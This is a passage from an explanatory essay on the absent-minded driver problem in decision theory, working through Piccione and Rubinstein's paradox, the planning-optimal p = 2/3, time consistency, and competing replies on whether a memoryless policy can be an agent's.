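# The absent-minded driver: can a policy with no consistent interpretation be an agent?

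## The driver's problem and the question it raises

The absent-minded driver is a problem in decision theory about a person who faces the same choice twice and, the second time, does not remember the first. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published it in 1997. The driver is on a road with two exits and cannot remember whether he has already passed one, so his whole policy is a single number, the probability that he turns off when he reaches an exit. Simple algebra shows which probability is best. Game theorists and philosophers have argued since the problem was published about what kind of decision-maker, if any, this policy describes.

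### The story and its decision tree

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man sitting in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. To get home, he has to take the highway and leave it at the second exit, for a payoff of 4. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0. If he drives past both, he cannot turn back and spends the night in a motel at the end of the highway, for a payoff of 1. The exits look identical, and he knows that when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed another. A note on the dashboard would solve his problem, so Piccione and Rubinstein rule out any external device that keeps track for him. The payoffs measure how much he values each outcome, scaled so that he prefers whichever gamble has the higher average payoff.

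Game theorists draw a problem of this kind as a tree. The root is the first exit, where the driver can exit or continue. Exiting ends the drive with a payoff of 0. Continuing leads to the second exit, where either choice ends the drive, with a payoff of 4 for exiting and 1 for continuing.

The driver's forgetting is represented by placing both exits in one information set, a group of decision points that the decider cannot tell apart. A policy (game theorists usually say "strategy") is a rule that determines what the driver does, possibly by chance, given the information he has. Because he has the same information at both exits, the policy must treat them alike. He does know that he is at an exit, and he can form a belief about which one it probably is.

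### Forgetting, and forgetting that one has been here before

A decider can be unsure of his place in a tree without having forgotten anything. Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *What You Earn from What You Learn*, distinguish information that a decider never observed, such as the other players' cards in poker, from information that he observed and later lost. Only the loss counts as imperfect recall. Formally, a decider has perfect recall if he reaches any two points in the same information set through the same sequence of information sets and actions, so that remembering what he saw and did could not help him tell the points apart. The driver lacks perfect recall because he can't tell the two exits apart, even though he reaches the second only after visiting the first and choosing to continue.

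Most forgetting is less peculiar than the driver's. Suppose a woman hides her spare key each morning, either under the mat or in a flowerpot, and by evening cannot remember which. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler version of this case, in which a player moves left or right and later cannot recall the move. The woman's two possible evenings share an information set, so she too has imperfect recall. But they lie on different branches of her tree, and no single day contains both. She can also avoid the problem completely by adopting a policy of always hiding the key under the mat and always looking there.

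The driver's two situations lie on the same path, because he can reach the second exit only by passing the first. Piccione and Rubinstein gave the name absent-mindedness to imperfect recall in which one path passes through the same information set more than once. *Conditional Recall* (2025) uses a result from earlier work by Ritzberger that perfect recall amounts to three independent conditions: players never forget what they did, they never forget what they knew, and past, present and future have a clear meaning for them. The driver's problem is more basic than forgetting a particular fact. His tree violates the third condition, because his only information set comes before itself.

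A counter would solve the driver's problem. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) points out that players who know how many actions came before can distinguish any two points on one path. A counter would not help the woman with the key, who already knows that it is evening.

The driver's problem does not have to be a failure of memory in the everyday sense. Piccione and Rubinstein also imagine a driver at the seventeenth exit who has a perfect mental picture of every intersection but still cannot work out that this one is the seventeenth. His failure is one of inference, but his decision tree is of the same kind.

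### The best plan

The driver plans his route while still in the bar. If he leaves nothing to chance, he has two policies. Always exiting earns 0, and always continuing earns 1. Neither takes him home, because getting home requires different actions at exits he cannot tell apart.

Now let him continue with probability p at each exit, with a fresh random draw every time. He leaves at the first exit with probability 1 − p and gets 0. He passes the first and leaves at the second with probability p(1 − p) and gets 4. He passes both with probability p² and gets 1. His expected payoff is therefore

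4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The curve bends downward everywhere, so that point is its maximum, and the payoff there is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. So p = 2/3 is planning-optimal, meaning it gives the highest expected payoff as judged before the drive.

| Rule | Chance of first exit (0) | Chance of home (4) | Chance of motel (1) | Expected payoff |
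|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always exit, p = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin, p = 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Best plan, p = 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |
| Always continue, p = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| With memory: continue, then exit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The best plan brings him home in two drives out of nine, slightly less often than the one in four he would get with a fair coin. It makes up for this by sending him to the disastrous area less often and to the motel more often. The payoff can be rewritten as 4/3 − 3(p − 2/3)², which shows that the exact value of p matters little. Using a fair coin lowers the payoff by only a twelfth of a unit, and continuing every time lowers it by a third of a unit.

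The last row of the table describes a driver who can remember passing an exit. He continues at the first exit, leaves at the second and earns 4 for certain. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) generalize this comparison in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*. They keep the tree and the payoffs, split the information sets only as much as perfect recall requires, and divide the best payoff after the split by the best payoff before it. This ratio, which they call the value of recall, is 3 in the driver's problem.

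If the driver could continue with probability p₁ at the first exit and p₂ at the second, his expected payoff would be 4p₁(1 − p₂) + p₁p₂, and he would set p₁ to 1 and p₂ to 0. He loses payoff because, without memory, he has to make the two equal. His p is a shared parameter, a single number that governs behaviour at several decision points. More intelligence or better knowledge of the road would not help him, because he already knows the road exactly.

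### Where the problem came from

The mathematician Harold Kuhn introduced the distinction between perfect and imperfect recall in 1953. His definition of a game did not allow a path to enter the same information set twice, which excluded the driver's problem. John Isbell took up such cases in 1957 and interpreted the decision maker as an organisation rather than a forgetful person. The organisation has many agents who share the same interests and act at different moments. Agents in different situations receive the same instruction, either because instructions must be kept simple or because the organisation cannot pass messages between agents. On this interpretation, the driver's p is a single instruction that applies to the agent at every intersection.

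Game theorists then largely ignored imperfect recall until Piccione and Rubinstein returned to it. They thought the driver's problem paradoxical because a driver who reconsiders at an exit seems to have reason to depart from the plan he made in the bar. *Games and Economic Behavior* published their paper in 1997 with responses from Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry, and from Pierpaolo Battigalli, Itzhak Gilboa, Adam Grove, Joseph Halpern and Barton Lipman. Nearly all the attention went to the driver, as Piccione and Rubinstein had expected, although they had not meant the example to be the centre of their paper.

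Interest in the problem has recently revived for practical reasons. Tewolde and colleagues list team games in which the members cannot communicate, privacy rules that require a system to delete what it has learned, and safety tests in which an AI agent must not be able to tell a simulation from the real world or remember whether it has been in a simulation before.

### Two meanings of "interpretation"

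The word in the title of the 1997 paper concerns what we can learn about a decider from a decision problem as written down. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) separates two things that are easy to confuse here: the phenomenon of absent-mindedness, as in the driver's story, and a formal model in which a path crosses an information set twice. The phenomenon involves no contradiction, but whether the model captures it is a separate question, as is what we must add to the model before it yields advice.

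In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), their reply to the other contributors, Piccione and Rubinstein list questions they think the usual model leaves open. Which decisions can the driver make, and can he decide when to decide? Is there a planning stage, or does he decide only as he acts? Can he change his policy on the road, and then change it again? May he use random devices? The answers affect what is rational for the driver, but not for a decider with perfect recall, so nobody had needed to write them into the model. In this first sense, interpreting the problem means saying what its decider can do and when. The question is whether some defensible description makes the driver rational at the exits as well as in the bar.

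The second meaning comes from the study of agency, where an observer starts instead with a system's behaviour and looks for beliefs and a goal to ascribe to it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of treating a system the intentional stance, and McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) give it a mathematical counterpart in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. Their observer knows how the system would respond to any series of inputs and ignores its inner workings. An attribution is a set of beliefs about the surroundings, together with a goal, under which that behaviour is optimal. The observer can choose whether to take the stance, and one system usually admits many attributions. The stance can apply even to a thermostat, whether or not a thermostat is "really" an agent.

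An interpretation is consistent if its beliefs, updated on what the system senses and does, still fit the system's behaviour at the next step. Suppose an observer credits the driver with full knowledge of the road and a wish for the highest payoff. This fits at the start of the drive, because no memoryless policy does better than continuing at each exit with probability p = 2/3. But once he has passed the first exit, the updated beliefs would place him at the second, where the best choice is to turn off for certain, and he still continues with probability 2/3.

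McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, work through a variant with infinitely many exits, in which only the second counts as success and the best p is 1/2. The beliefs they attribute to this driver fail in the same way. The failure is specific to this goal. Every system has some attribution that fits it, if only a trivial one such as a goal that no behaviour could affect. So the question in its second sense is whether a policy can be an agent's policy for a given goal when it is the best available for that goal but no beliefs about the goal, updated correctly along the way, fit the policy throughout.

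### Five views of the driver

Piccione and Rubinstein themselves hold that the problem is not fully described, and that the driver can reason in several ways until someone specifies when he decides and how much of his later behavior he controls. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that he decides at one exit at a time and controls only his turn there, and that a careful analysis on those terms removes the paradox. Wei Dai (2009), in a blog post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, has him choose a policy, so that at each exit he only needs to remember or recompute the best plan and follow it. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, proposes rewriting the problem so that no path passes through the same information set twice, which turns the driver into several deciders who share one rule. McGregor and colleagues treat agency as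 an interpretation, so whether the driver is an agent depends on which beliefs and goals an observer can attribute to him, and on whether those attributions must hold from one exit to the next.

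## The view that the problem is not fully described

Piccione and Rubinstein's case for this view starts with a driver who makes a plan in the bar, then works out again what he should do when he reaches an exit, and gets a different answer. He has learned nothing new, because he always knew he would reach at least one exit, and his preferences have not changed.

### The paradox without a coin

If the driver has no random device, his best plan is to continue at every exit. A driver who always continues passes both exits on every drive, so when he comes to one he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Turning off would earn him 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, an average of 2. Keeping to his plan would earn 1, so he now wants to turn off.

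But a driver who reaches this conclusion at an exit would have turned off at the first one and never reached the second. So he must be at the first exit, where turning off earns 0, and he wants to continue. Piccione and Rubinstein call this reasoning circular because each answer undermines the belief that led to it.

Piccione and Rubinstein trace the trouble to a conflict between two principles. The first is that someone who has chosen the best plan need not check it again unless his information or preferences change. The second is that a person should always do what has the highest expected payoff given his present beliefs. The two principles never conflict for someone with perfect recall.

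### The paradox with a coin

If the driver can randomize, he leaves the bar with the plan p = 2/3. He visits the first exit on every drive and the second on a fraction p of drives, so a fraction 1/(1 + p) of his visits to exits are to the first. For p = 2/3 this is 3/5, which Piccione and Rubinstein take as his belief that he is at the first exit.

Suppose he holds this belief fixed and chooses a new p, to use now and at any later exit. If he is at the first exit, his prospects are 4p − 3p², just as they were in the bar. If he is at the second, they are 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. His expected payoff is

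(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p) = 8/5 + (6/5)p − (9/5)p².

The driver's expected payoff, as he calculates it at an exit, is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 9/5. Keeping p = 2/3 would give 8/5. He prefers to switch because he now assigns a probability of 2/5 to already being at the second exit, where turning off is the right move. But a driver who switched to p = 1/3 at the first exit on every drive, and kept to it, would average only 1, compared with 4/3 under his original plan.

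The belief of 3/5 also depends on the plan that he is about to give up. A driver who uses p = 1/3 should believe with probability 3/4 that he is at the first exit, and the best p for that belief is 1/2. If he uses 1/2, the same reasoning leads him to 5/12. In general it takes him from p to 2/3 − p/2, and repeating it converges to 4/9, the only value it leaves unchanged. Piccione and Rubinstein call a policy time consistent if a driver who is following it never has reason, at an exit, to prefer another policy for the rest of the drive. Only p = 4/9 passes this test, and its expected payoff of 32/27, or about 1.19, is lower than that of the best plan.

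The driver would prefer to keep the plan only if he were certain that he had not yet passed an exit. If he gives probability α to being at the first exit, and α is not too small, his preferred p is (7α − 3)/(6α), which equals the planned 2/3 only when α is 1. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a rule that divides the weight of each drive equally among the exits visited on it, which puts him at the first exit with probability 2/3. He then prefers p = 5/12. They have no firm view about which rule for beliefs is right. Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, repeat the calculation and conclude that the driver's problem has no sequential equilibrium unless α is 1. Sequential equilibrium, a standard solution in game theory, requires players to act optimally at every point given their beliefs.

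### What the tree leaves open

Piccione and Rubinstein conclude that the usual model of imperfect recall is deficient. A decision tree with its information sets and payoffs does not determine how the driver should reason, because it omits several facts about him.

One missing fact is whether the driver decides at the exits or only carries out a decision he made in the bar. If he decides only in the bar, he has nothing to reconsider and p = 2/3 stands. If he decides at the exits, the modeller has to specify how much a decision at one exit determines what he does at later ones. Piccione and Rubinstein describe two extreme assumptions. If the driver takes his behaviour at any other exit as given, p = 2/3 is stable. If he expects to adopt at a later exit whichever rule he adopts now, only p = 4/9 is stable. They find some appeal in both assumptions but think neither is universally valid.

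The tree also does not show whether he remembers his plan. He could forget how many exits he has passed and still remember what he decided in the bar. The tree does not show what prompts him to reconsider, either. If he reconsiders only on some occasions, doing so may be a clue to where he is. Finally, it does not show whether he has a coin to flip. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that rational choice is always choice from a given set of alternatives, and they see no reason why the set has to include random ones.

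They write that commitment to the best plan is "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but they have difficulty explaining how a driver who thinks for himself at the exits would arrive at it. One solution they mention is to give up maximizing expected payoff there. In Leonard Savage's decision theory, the states of the world that a person is uncertain about do not depend on what he does. But whether the driver is at the second exit does depend on what he does, since he gets there only by continuing at the first.

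### How Piccione and Rubinstein sorted the replies

In their response to the other contributors, Piccione and Rubinstein classify the replies by whether the driver plans before he sets out and whether, at an exit, he can control what he does later.

In *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (1997), Battigalli lets a decision-maker change his present action but expects him to follow the original plan wherever that plan would lead him. If he notices no departure from the plan, he will believe there has been none and carry on as before. Battigalli argues that if the decision-maker can alter his own later beliefs, the modeller should include this in the tree, which would then describe a different problem. One of the tests that the computer scientist Joseph Halpern considers in *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees* (1997) instead allows the driver to revise his whole plan, but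 assumes that he does so only at the first exit.

| Account | Does he plan in the bar? | What can he change at an exit? | Does p = 2/3 survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccione and Rubinstein's paradox | Yes | This turn and every later one | No |
| Battigalli | Yes | This turn, and later turns that the plan would never reach | Yes |
| Halpern | Yes | The whole plan, but only at the first exit | Yes |
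| Aumann, Hart and Perry | Yes | This turn only | Yes |
| Gilboa | No | This turn only | Yes |

Barton Lipman's contribution describes another approach, in which the driver assumes that whatever he picks now he will also follow at any later exit, and this leads to p = 4/9. The other four replies all lead to 2/3, so they differ mainly on why a driver would keep to the best plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein are not surprised that adding specific assumptions removes the paradox, but they question whether those assumptions are compelling. Halpern's test, for instance, might make sense if the driver infers from his wish to change the plan that he is at the first exit, since he would have changed it at the first opportunity. They ask why he should not also infer something from having no wish to change it.

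### What the driver knows and where he is in the tree

Halpern makes his larger argument, about information sets, with another problem from Piccione and Rubinstein's paper. Chance moves left or right with equal probability. The player sees the move and can stop, for a payoff of 2, or go on. If he goes on, he forgets which way chance moved and has to guess. If chance moved left, guessing "left" earns 3 and guessing "right" loses 6. If chance moved right, guessing "right" earns 4 and guessing "left" loses 2.

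His best plan is to stop after left, go on after right, and always guess "right", which earns 3 on average. If chance moves left, under this plan he stops and takes 2, but he could earn 3 by going on and guessing "left". *From rules to runs* (2015) calculates that he averages 3.5 if he switches plans whenever chance moves left and otherwise keeps to the old one. No plan that the decision tree allows can earn that much.

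Halpern argues that the switch works only if the player knows, when he guesses, which plan he is following. But he follows the new plan only after chance moves left, so knowing his plan also tells him how chance moved, which the game tree assumes he cannot remember. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs* quotes Halpern's conclusion that the situations an agent cannot distinguish and the nodes in one information set "may be two quite different notions".

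The driver could use the same trick if he may switch plans on the road and always knows which plan he is on. He leaves the bar with the plan "continue". At the first exit he continues and switches to the plan "exit", so he turns off at the next one and gets home every time. His memory of the current plan serves the same purpose as the dashboard note that Piccione and Rubinstein ruled out.

Halpern proposes supplementing the tree with an account of the decider's states and procedure. Halpern (2018) sets out the method in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*. Computer scientists developed it to describe networks of communicating machines. The modeller describes the environment separately from the agent. The environment's state includes how far play has gone, while the agent's local state contains all the information he has at that moment. A protocol assigns an action, or a probability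 for each action, to every local state. A run is a complete history of how the environment and the agent change over time, and a system is the set of possible runs.

In this framework the modeller derives the information sets from the agent's local states instead of specifying them directly. The agent cannot distinguish two points if his local state is the same at both. Switching plans becomes one of his actions, and his current plan becomes part of his local state if he keeps track of it. The modeller therefore has to decide whether the agent can switch plans and whether he remembers having done so. Halpern holds that no time inconsistency remains, whatever the modeller decides.

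If the driver's local state at either exit is just "at an exit", his protocol is a single probability p, and he cannot carry a new plan from one exit to the next. If his local state also includes a plan that he can change, he may be able to tell when he is at the second exit. The paradox comes from assuming that he can change his plan but still cannot tell the exits apart.

A driver who forgets his plan can work it out again from the layout of the road, because only one value of p is best. Halpern and Pass show that this can fail in other problems. They change the guessing problem so that a correct guess earns 3 and a wrong guess loses 6, for both left and right. Two plans are now equally good. The player can go on only after right and guess "right", or go on only after left and guess "left". A player who has gone on and forgotten which plan he chose has no basis for a guess. Halpern and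 Pass suggest that a prudent player might stop after both left and right.

The same gaps cause problems in games with several players. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) note that some finite games with imperfect recall have no equilibrium when players randomize separately at each information set. They attribute such failures to "deeper conceptual unclarities" that already arise with a single decision-maker, as in the driver's problem.

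### Formalisms that exclude the driver's tree

Some theorists rule out the problem by not allowing a path to pass through the same information set twice. Battigalli notes that Reinhard Selten's definition of a game does this, as Kuhn's did. In other frameworks, the restriction follows from how the theorist represents choices.

Rapsch (2024), in *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II*, extends a theory by Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger to handle random processes in continuous time. In this theory an option is a set of final outcomes, and two different options at the same point cannot share an outcome. The driver's tree breaks this rule. "Exit" would have to contain the disastrous area and home, because he reaches each by exiting. "Continue" would have to contain home and the motel, because he must continue at least once to reach either. Home would then belong to both options. Rapsch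 proves that no path in a stochastic extensive form visits an information set twice, and calls this the Heraclitus property.

Streufert (2012), in *Specifying Nodes as Sets of Actions*, identifies each point in a tree by the set of actions leading to it, ignoring their order. This notation has a similar limit, since it works only for games without absent-mindedness. The driver reaches the second exit by continuing once and the motel by continuing twice, but the set of actions is the same in both cases.

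A stochastic extensive form can still represent the driver's story through Gilboa's two-agent version, a construction included in Rapsch's 2025 dissertation, *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*. Since much of the paradox disappears in such versions, Rapsch suspects that the paradox came from the original model rather than from the story. Rapsch thus agrees with Piccione and Rubinstein that the usual tree is a poor guide. But they object that a model with separate agents rules out by definition a driver who controls his later turn, so in their view adopting it answers one of the open questions without argument.

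Other formalisms keep the repeated information set. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) uses a definition of games that allows absent-mindedness. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) replaces the tree with a diagram that has one node for the driver's rule and another for each occasion on which he applies it. The diagram shows that one rule can lead him to continue at the first exit and turn off at the second. A tree that crosses an information set twice is therefore mathematically usable, but this does not settle what the driver can decide when he reaches an exit.

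### The consequence for agency, and an objection

Piccione and Rubinstein write about rationality rather than agency, but their view has consequences for both. The same tree and the same p = 2/3 fit a man who decided everything in the bar and now only carries out his decision, a man who decides afresh at each exit, and Isbell's organisation with an agent at each exit. The first man makes no decision on the road that could be rational or irrational, while the second makes one or two. In the organisation, it is unclear whether the agent at the exit decides or the organisation that instructs him does. On this view, the question of whether the driver is an agent has no answer until someone completes the description.

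The strongest objection is that the story already gives enough detail to settle what the driver can change. He forgets, and he has no note on the dashboard, so he can't carry a new plan from the first exit to the second. He can change only his present turn. Aumann, Hart and Perry argue along these lines, and complain that Piccione and Rubinstein have not given an explicit scenario that contains a paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that nobody could produce an explicit barber who shaves all and only those who do not shave themselves.

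Piccione and Rubinstein have two further replies to the claim that the driver cannot control his later turn. The first, directed at Battigalli, is that a person can sometimes send an order when he cannot send information. An officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still be able to order it to fire. This does not help the driver much, because an order that differed from his original plan would tell him that he had already passed an exit. Their second, stronger reply is that the driver faces identical circumstances at both exits, so he may expect to reason at the second as he reasons now, even if he remembers nothing. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" would convince him that a change he makes now is a single exception.

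Piccione and Rubinstein also offer a variant in which the driver can control his later turns. At each exit he runs a computer program that calculates the rational p. He can then type Y to act on the result, or N to replace the program with one that uses some other probability of continuing from then on. Suppose that the program gives 2/3 and he believes he would have typed Y at any earlier exit. By the calculation above, he should type N whenever the replacement probability is between 0 and 2/3. Only a program that gives 4/9 never gives him a reason to type N. They admit that one can easily devise other tests that 4/9 fails.

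The objection is weakest when the driver has no coin. Suppose he controls only his current choice. If his plan is to continue, exiting now is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1, so he wants to exit. If his plan is to exit, he must be at the first exit, and he would do better to continue now and exit at the next one, which yields 4. Neither plan is stable, even though he does not control his later choice. Piccione and Rubinstein reject the suggestion that this version is of little interest, and think it shows the paradox at full strength. Assuming that the driver controls only one choice removes the paradox only if he can also toss a coin at each exit, and the original story does not give him one.

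## The view that the driver decides one exit at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry think the driver's story implies that he controls only one turn at a time. In *The Absent-Minded Driver* they agree that he has different things to consider at an exit than he did in the bar, but they deny that this gives him a reason to abandon his plan, provided he can use a coin.

### What the driver can settle at an exit

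Their case rests on two observations, which the pseudonymous blogger dadadarren summarizes in *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities* (2021). First, the driver's decision at an exit determines what he does there and has no effect on what he does at the other exit. Piccione and Rubinstein quote Aumann, Hart and Perry as writing that he cannot determine the action "at the other intersection", because he isn't there. Second, the driver knows that he will decide the same way at the other exit, or already has.

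In the calculation that produced the paradox, the driver chose a new p for the present exit and any later one. Here he chooses the best p for the present exit alone, given his predicted probability q of continuing at the other exit. Since he reasons the same way at both exits, a value of p can be right only if it is a best choice when q has that same value. Aumann, Hart and Perry call such a value action-optimal.

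The driver first holds q fixed and compares his possible turns, then requires p and q to match. The order matters because if he made them match first, he would be comparing whole policies, as he did in the bar. As dadadarren describes it, the driver plays a coordination game with himself at the other exit, and each takes the other's behaviour as given.

### Calculating the test

The driver needs a belief about where he is. If he weights every visit to an exit equally, as he did when he reconsidered his whole plan, he assigns probability 1/(1 + q) to being at the first exit and q/(1 + q) to being at the second. This rule is called thirding. His present choice does not affect this belief, because if he is at the second exit, he has already made the choice that brought him there.

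Now he compares continuing with exiting. At the first exit, turning off earns 0. Continuing takes him to the second exit, where he turns off with probability 1 − q and gets 4, or continues with probability q and gets 1, for an average of 4 − 3q. At the second exit, turning off earns 4 and continuing earns 1, so continuing costs him 3. His expected gain from continuing rather than exiting is therefore

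[1/(1 + q)] × (4 − 3q) − [q/(1 + q)] × 3 = (4 − 6q)/(1 + q).

He should continue for certain if q is below 2/3, where the gain is positive, and turn off for certain if q is above 2/3, where the gain is negative. The gain is zero only at q = 2/3.

| q, used at the other exit | Belief that this is the first exit | Value of exiting now | Value of continuing now | Gain from continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
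| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4/9 | 9/13 | 16/13 | 28/13 | 12/13 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 8/5 | 8/5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

A driver who always exits or always continues fails the test (first and last rows). The value 4/9, which Piccione and Rubinstein found to be the only time-consistent one, also fails, because a driver who uses it at the other exit should always continue at this one. That leaves p = 2/3, the plan he made in the bar.

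At q = 2/3, exiting and continuing are both worth 8/5, so every probability of continuing is equally good. The driver has no reason to depart from 2/3, but he also has no reason to prefer it if he considers only the current exit. The requirement that he use the same probability at both exits singles out 2/3. Aumann, Hart and Perry hold that an absent-minded driver can coordinate his decisions only before he sets out, so at the exits he depends on a plan he has already made.

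### Why the best plan passes

The result doesn't depend on these particular payoffs, because the gain at an exit is the slope of the planning-stage payoff divided by the expected number of exits he visits on a drive. The planning-stage payoff is 4p − 3p², and its slope at p = q is 4 − 6q, the numerator of the gain. The denominator, 1 + q, is the expected number of visits.

To see why, suppose that the driver has been using a fair coin and raises his probability of continuing from 0.50 to 0.51. At the first exit, continuing is worth 2.5 more than exiting, so this adds 0.01 × 2.5 = 0.025 to his average payoff. He reaches the second exit on only half his drives, and continuing there is worth 3 less than exiting, so this subtracts 0.01 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.015. Together the two changes add 0.01. The true increase is 0.0097 because the two changes interact slightly, but as the change in probability gets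 smaller, the interaction shrinks much faster than the two changes do, so it does not affect the slope.

When the driver is at an exit, he considers the same two effects and weights each by his belief that he is at that exit. This belief is the frequency of visits to that exit divided by the total number of visits. Dividing by the total cannot turn a gain into a loss, so he has a reason to change his turn at an exit only if a small change of policy would have raised his expected payoff when he was planning in the bar. No small change to the best plan would have raised it.

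The argument requires thirding. Piccione and Rubinstein note that the plan fails the test under their alternative rule for beliefs, which is a form of halfing. That rule puts the driver at the first exit with probability 2/3, so his expected gain from continuing rather than exiting is (2/3) × 2 − (1/3) × 3 = 1/3, and he wants to continue for certain. Under this rule, the one-turn test would select a probability of continuing of about 0.74, which earns slightly less than the best plan.

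Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, prove for such games in general that the policies that pass the one-turn test with thirding are exactly those that satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions for the planning-stage payoff. These are the standard conditions for a maximum when the variables have limits, as probabilities do. At a point that satisfies them, the payoff has no upward slope in any permitted direction.

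This is useful in practice because finding the best plan is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for every decision tree. To find a policy that passes the test, a computer can start with any policy and keep adjusting the probabilities to raise the payoff, though on some roads it may stop at a policy worse than the best. In their 2026 work on algorithms, Tewolde and colleagues use the same test and call a policy that passes it a CDT equilibrium, after causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes. The player considers deviating "just this one time" and assumes that she follows the policy everywhere else.

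### The same test in Piccione and Rubinstein's paper

Piccione and Rubinstein had described this test themselves. Economists often treat a person whose preferences change over time as a series of selves, each of whom makes one decision and cannot control the others. Robert Strotz introduced this approach in 1956. The usual version has one self for each information set. The driver has only one information set, so a single self would control his decisions at both exits, and this leads to 4/9.

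In Piccione and Rubinstein's modified multiself approach, the driver has a "twin-self" who follows the original policy if the driver has to act again, whatever the present self does. The two selves must use the same probability when both follow the policy, but either can consider deviating on his own turn alone. A policy is modified multiself consistent if, at every information set it reaches, no available action has a higher expected payoff than those the policy uses there, given beliefs that match the frequency of visits.

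Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every planning-optimal policy meets this condition, and they acknowledge help from Aumann and the game theorist Roger Myerson with this part of their paper. They write that the inconsistency "evaporates" if one accepts the modified approach. The two sides therefore agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether a driver has to reason in this way.

### Battigalli's condition

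Battigalli starts from a different question, what a decision-maker can accomplish by changing her plan partway, and reaches a related condition. His main example is a variant of the guessing problem in which the player never passes through the same information set twice. She can stop and take 3, or accept 2 and enter a game of chance. Chance then moves left or right, and she sees which. She can keep her 2 or give it up to guess which way chance moved, but by the time she guesses, she has forgotten. A correct guess of "left" earns 5, and a correct guess of "right" earns 6.

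Her best plan is to enter the game, keep the 2 after left, go on after right, and guess "right". When she sees left, she would like to go on and guess "left" instead. Battigalli objects that she cannot make this change, and illustrates this by giving the guess to a teammate. If the first player goes on after left, the teammate, when asked to guess, will infer that chance moved right and guess "right". Once the woman has forgotten what she saw, she is in the teammate's position, because she still assumes that she followed her original plan.

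For Battigalli, a plan both lists instructions and coordinates what the decision-maker expects of herself at different times. He calls a policy constrained time consistent if, at every information set it reaches, she cannot gain by changing her action there while keeping to the policy at the other information sets it reaches. When she considers such a change, she may also revise her behaviour at information sets that the policy would never reach, because if she arrived at one, she would know that she had departed from the plan.

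Battigalli's condition is in general stricter than the modified multiself condition. A policy meets it only if that policy, and every other policy that leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, is modified multiself consistent. The best plan always meets it. In the driver's problem, no two policies give the same outcome probabilities, because he reaches his only information set on every drive. The two conditions are therefore equivalent there, both to each other and to action-optimality, and all three select p = 2/3.

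### Taylor's theorem and its limits

Jessica Taylor proved a more general version in 2016. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) cites the result. Taylor considers a system that moves through a series of states. It receives an observation in each state and has no memory, so its policy assigns probabilities to actions based only on the current observation. It may pass through the same state many times, as long as the expected number of steps is finite.

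Fix a policy, and let F(s) be the expected number of visits to state s. Let Q(s, a) be the expected payoff of taking action a in state s now and following the policy from then on. When the system observes o, it assigns each state that produces o a probability proportional to F(s), which is thirding again. Taylor's theorem is that if a policy is planning-optimal, then every action it ever takes on observing o has the highest possible value of

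Σ F(s) Q(s, a),

where the sum covers the states that produce o.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a planning-optimal policy sometimes takes action b on observing o, although action a has a higher sum. Moving a small amount of probability, ε, from b to a changes the expected payoff by about ε[Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)] on each visit to a state s that produces o. Over all expected visits, the total change is about ε Σ F(s)[Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)], which is positive. The new policy is therefore better than the old one from the outset, so the old one was not planning-optimal.

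For the driver, F is 1 at the first exit and q at the second, and the sum is again 4 − 6q. Taylor also applies the theorem to problems in which someone predicts an agent's choice by running a copy of the agent. In these problems, Taylor counts the copy's choice as one of the agent's own.

*Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) uses the same link between the two stages. In its model, a person who receives a series of offers faces the driver's problem with a random element, because the proposer may vary the offers. Checking her choice at each information set leads to the same equilibria as optimizing her policy in advance, so an analyst can find these equilibria without specifying what the recipient believes about the date.

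The link can fail if the decider's beliefs do not match how often they visit each decision point. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, the economist Board drops the assumption that each decision point belongs to exactly one information set, and constructs a case in which a planning-optimal policy is not action-optimal.

A variant of the driver's problem shows how this can happen. Suppose he recognizes the first exit when he is there, but at the second exit thinks he is equally likely to be at either. His best plan is to continue when he recognizes the first exit and turn off otherwise, which gets him home every time. But at the second exit he values turning off at 2, the average of 0 and 4. He values continuing at 2.5, because he would expect to get home (4) if this were the first exit and reach the motel (1) if it were the second. So he departs from a perfect plan because he thinks he might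 be at the first exit, which is never true when he is unsure. The original driver does not make this mistake, because over many drives with p = 2/3, three-fifths of his visits really are to the first exit.

### Valuing the drive differently without changing the plan

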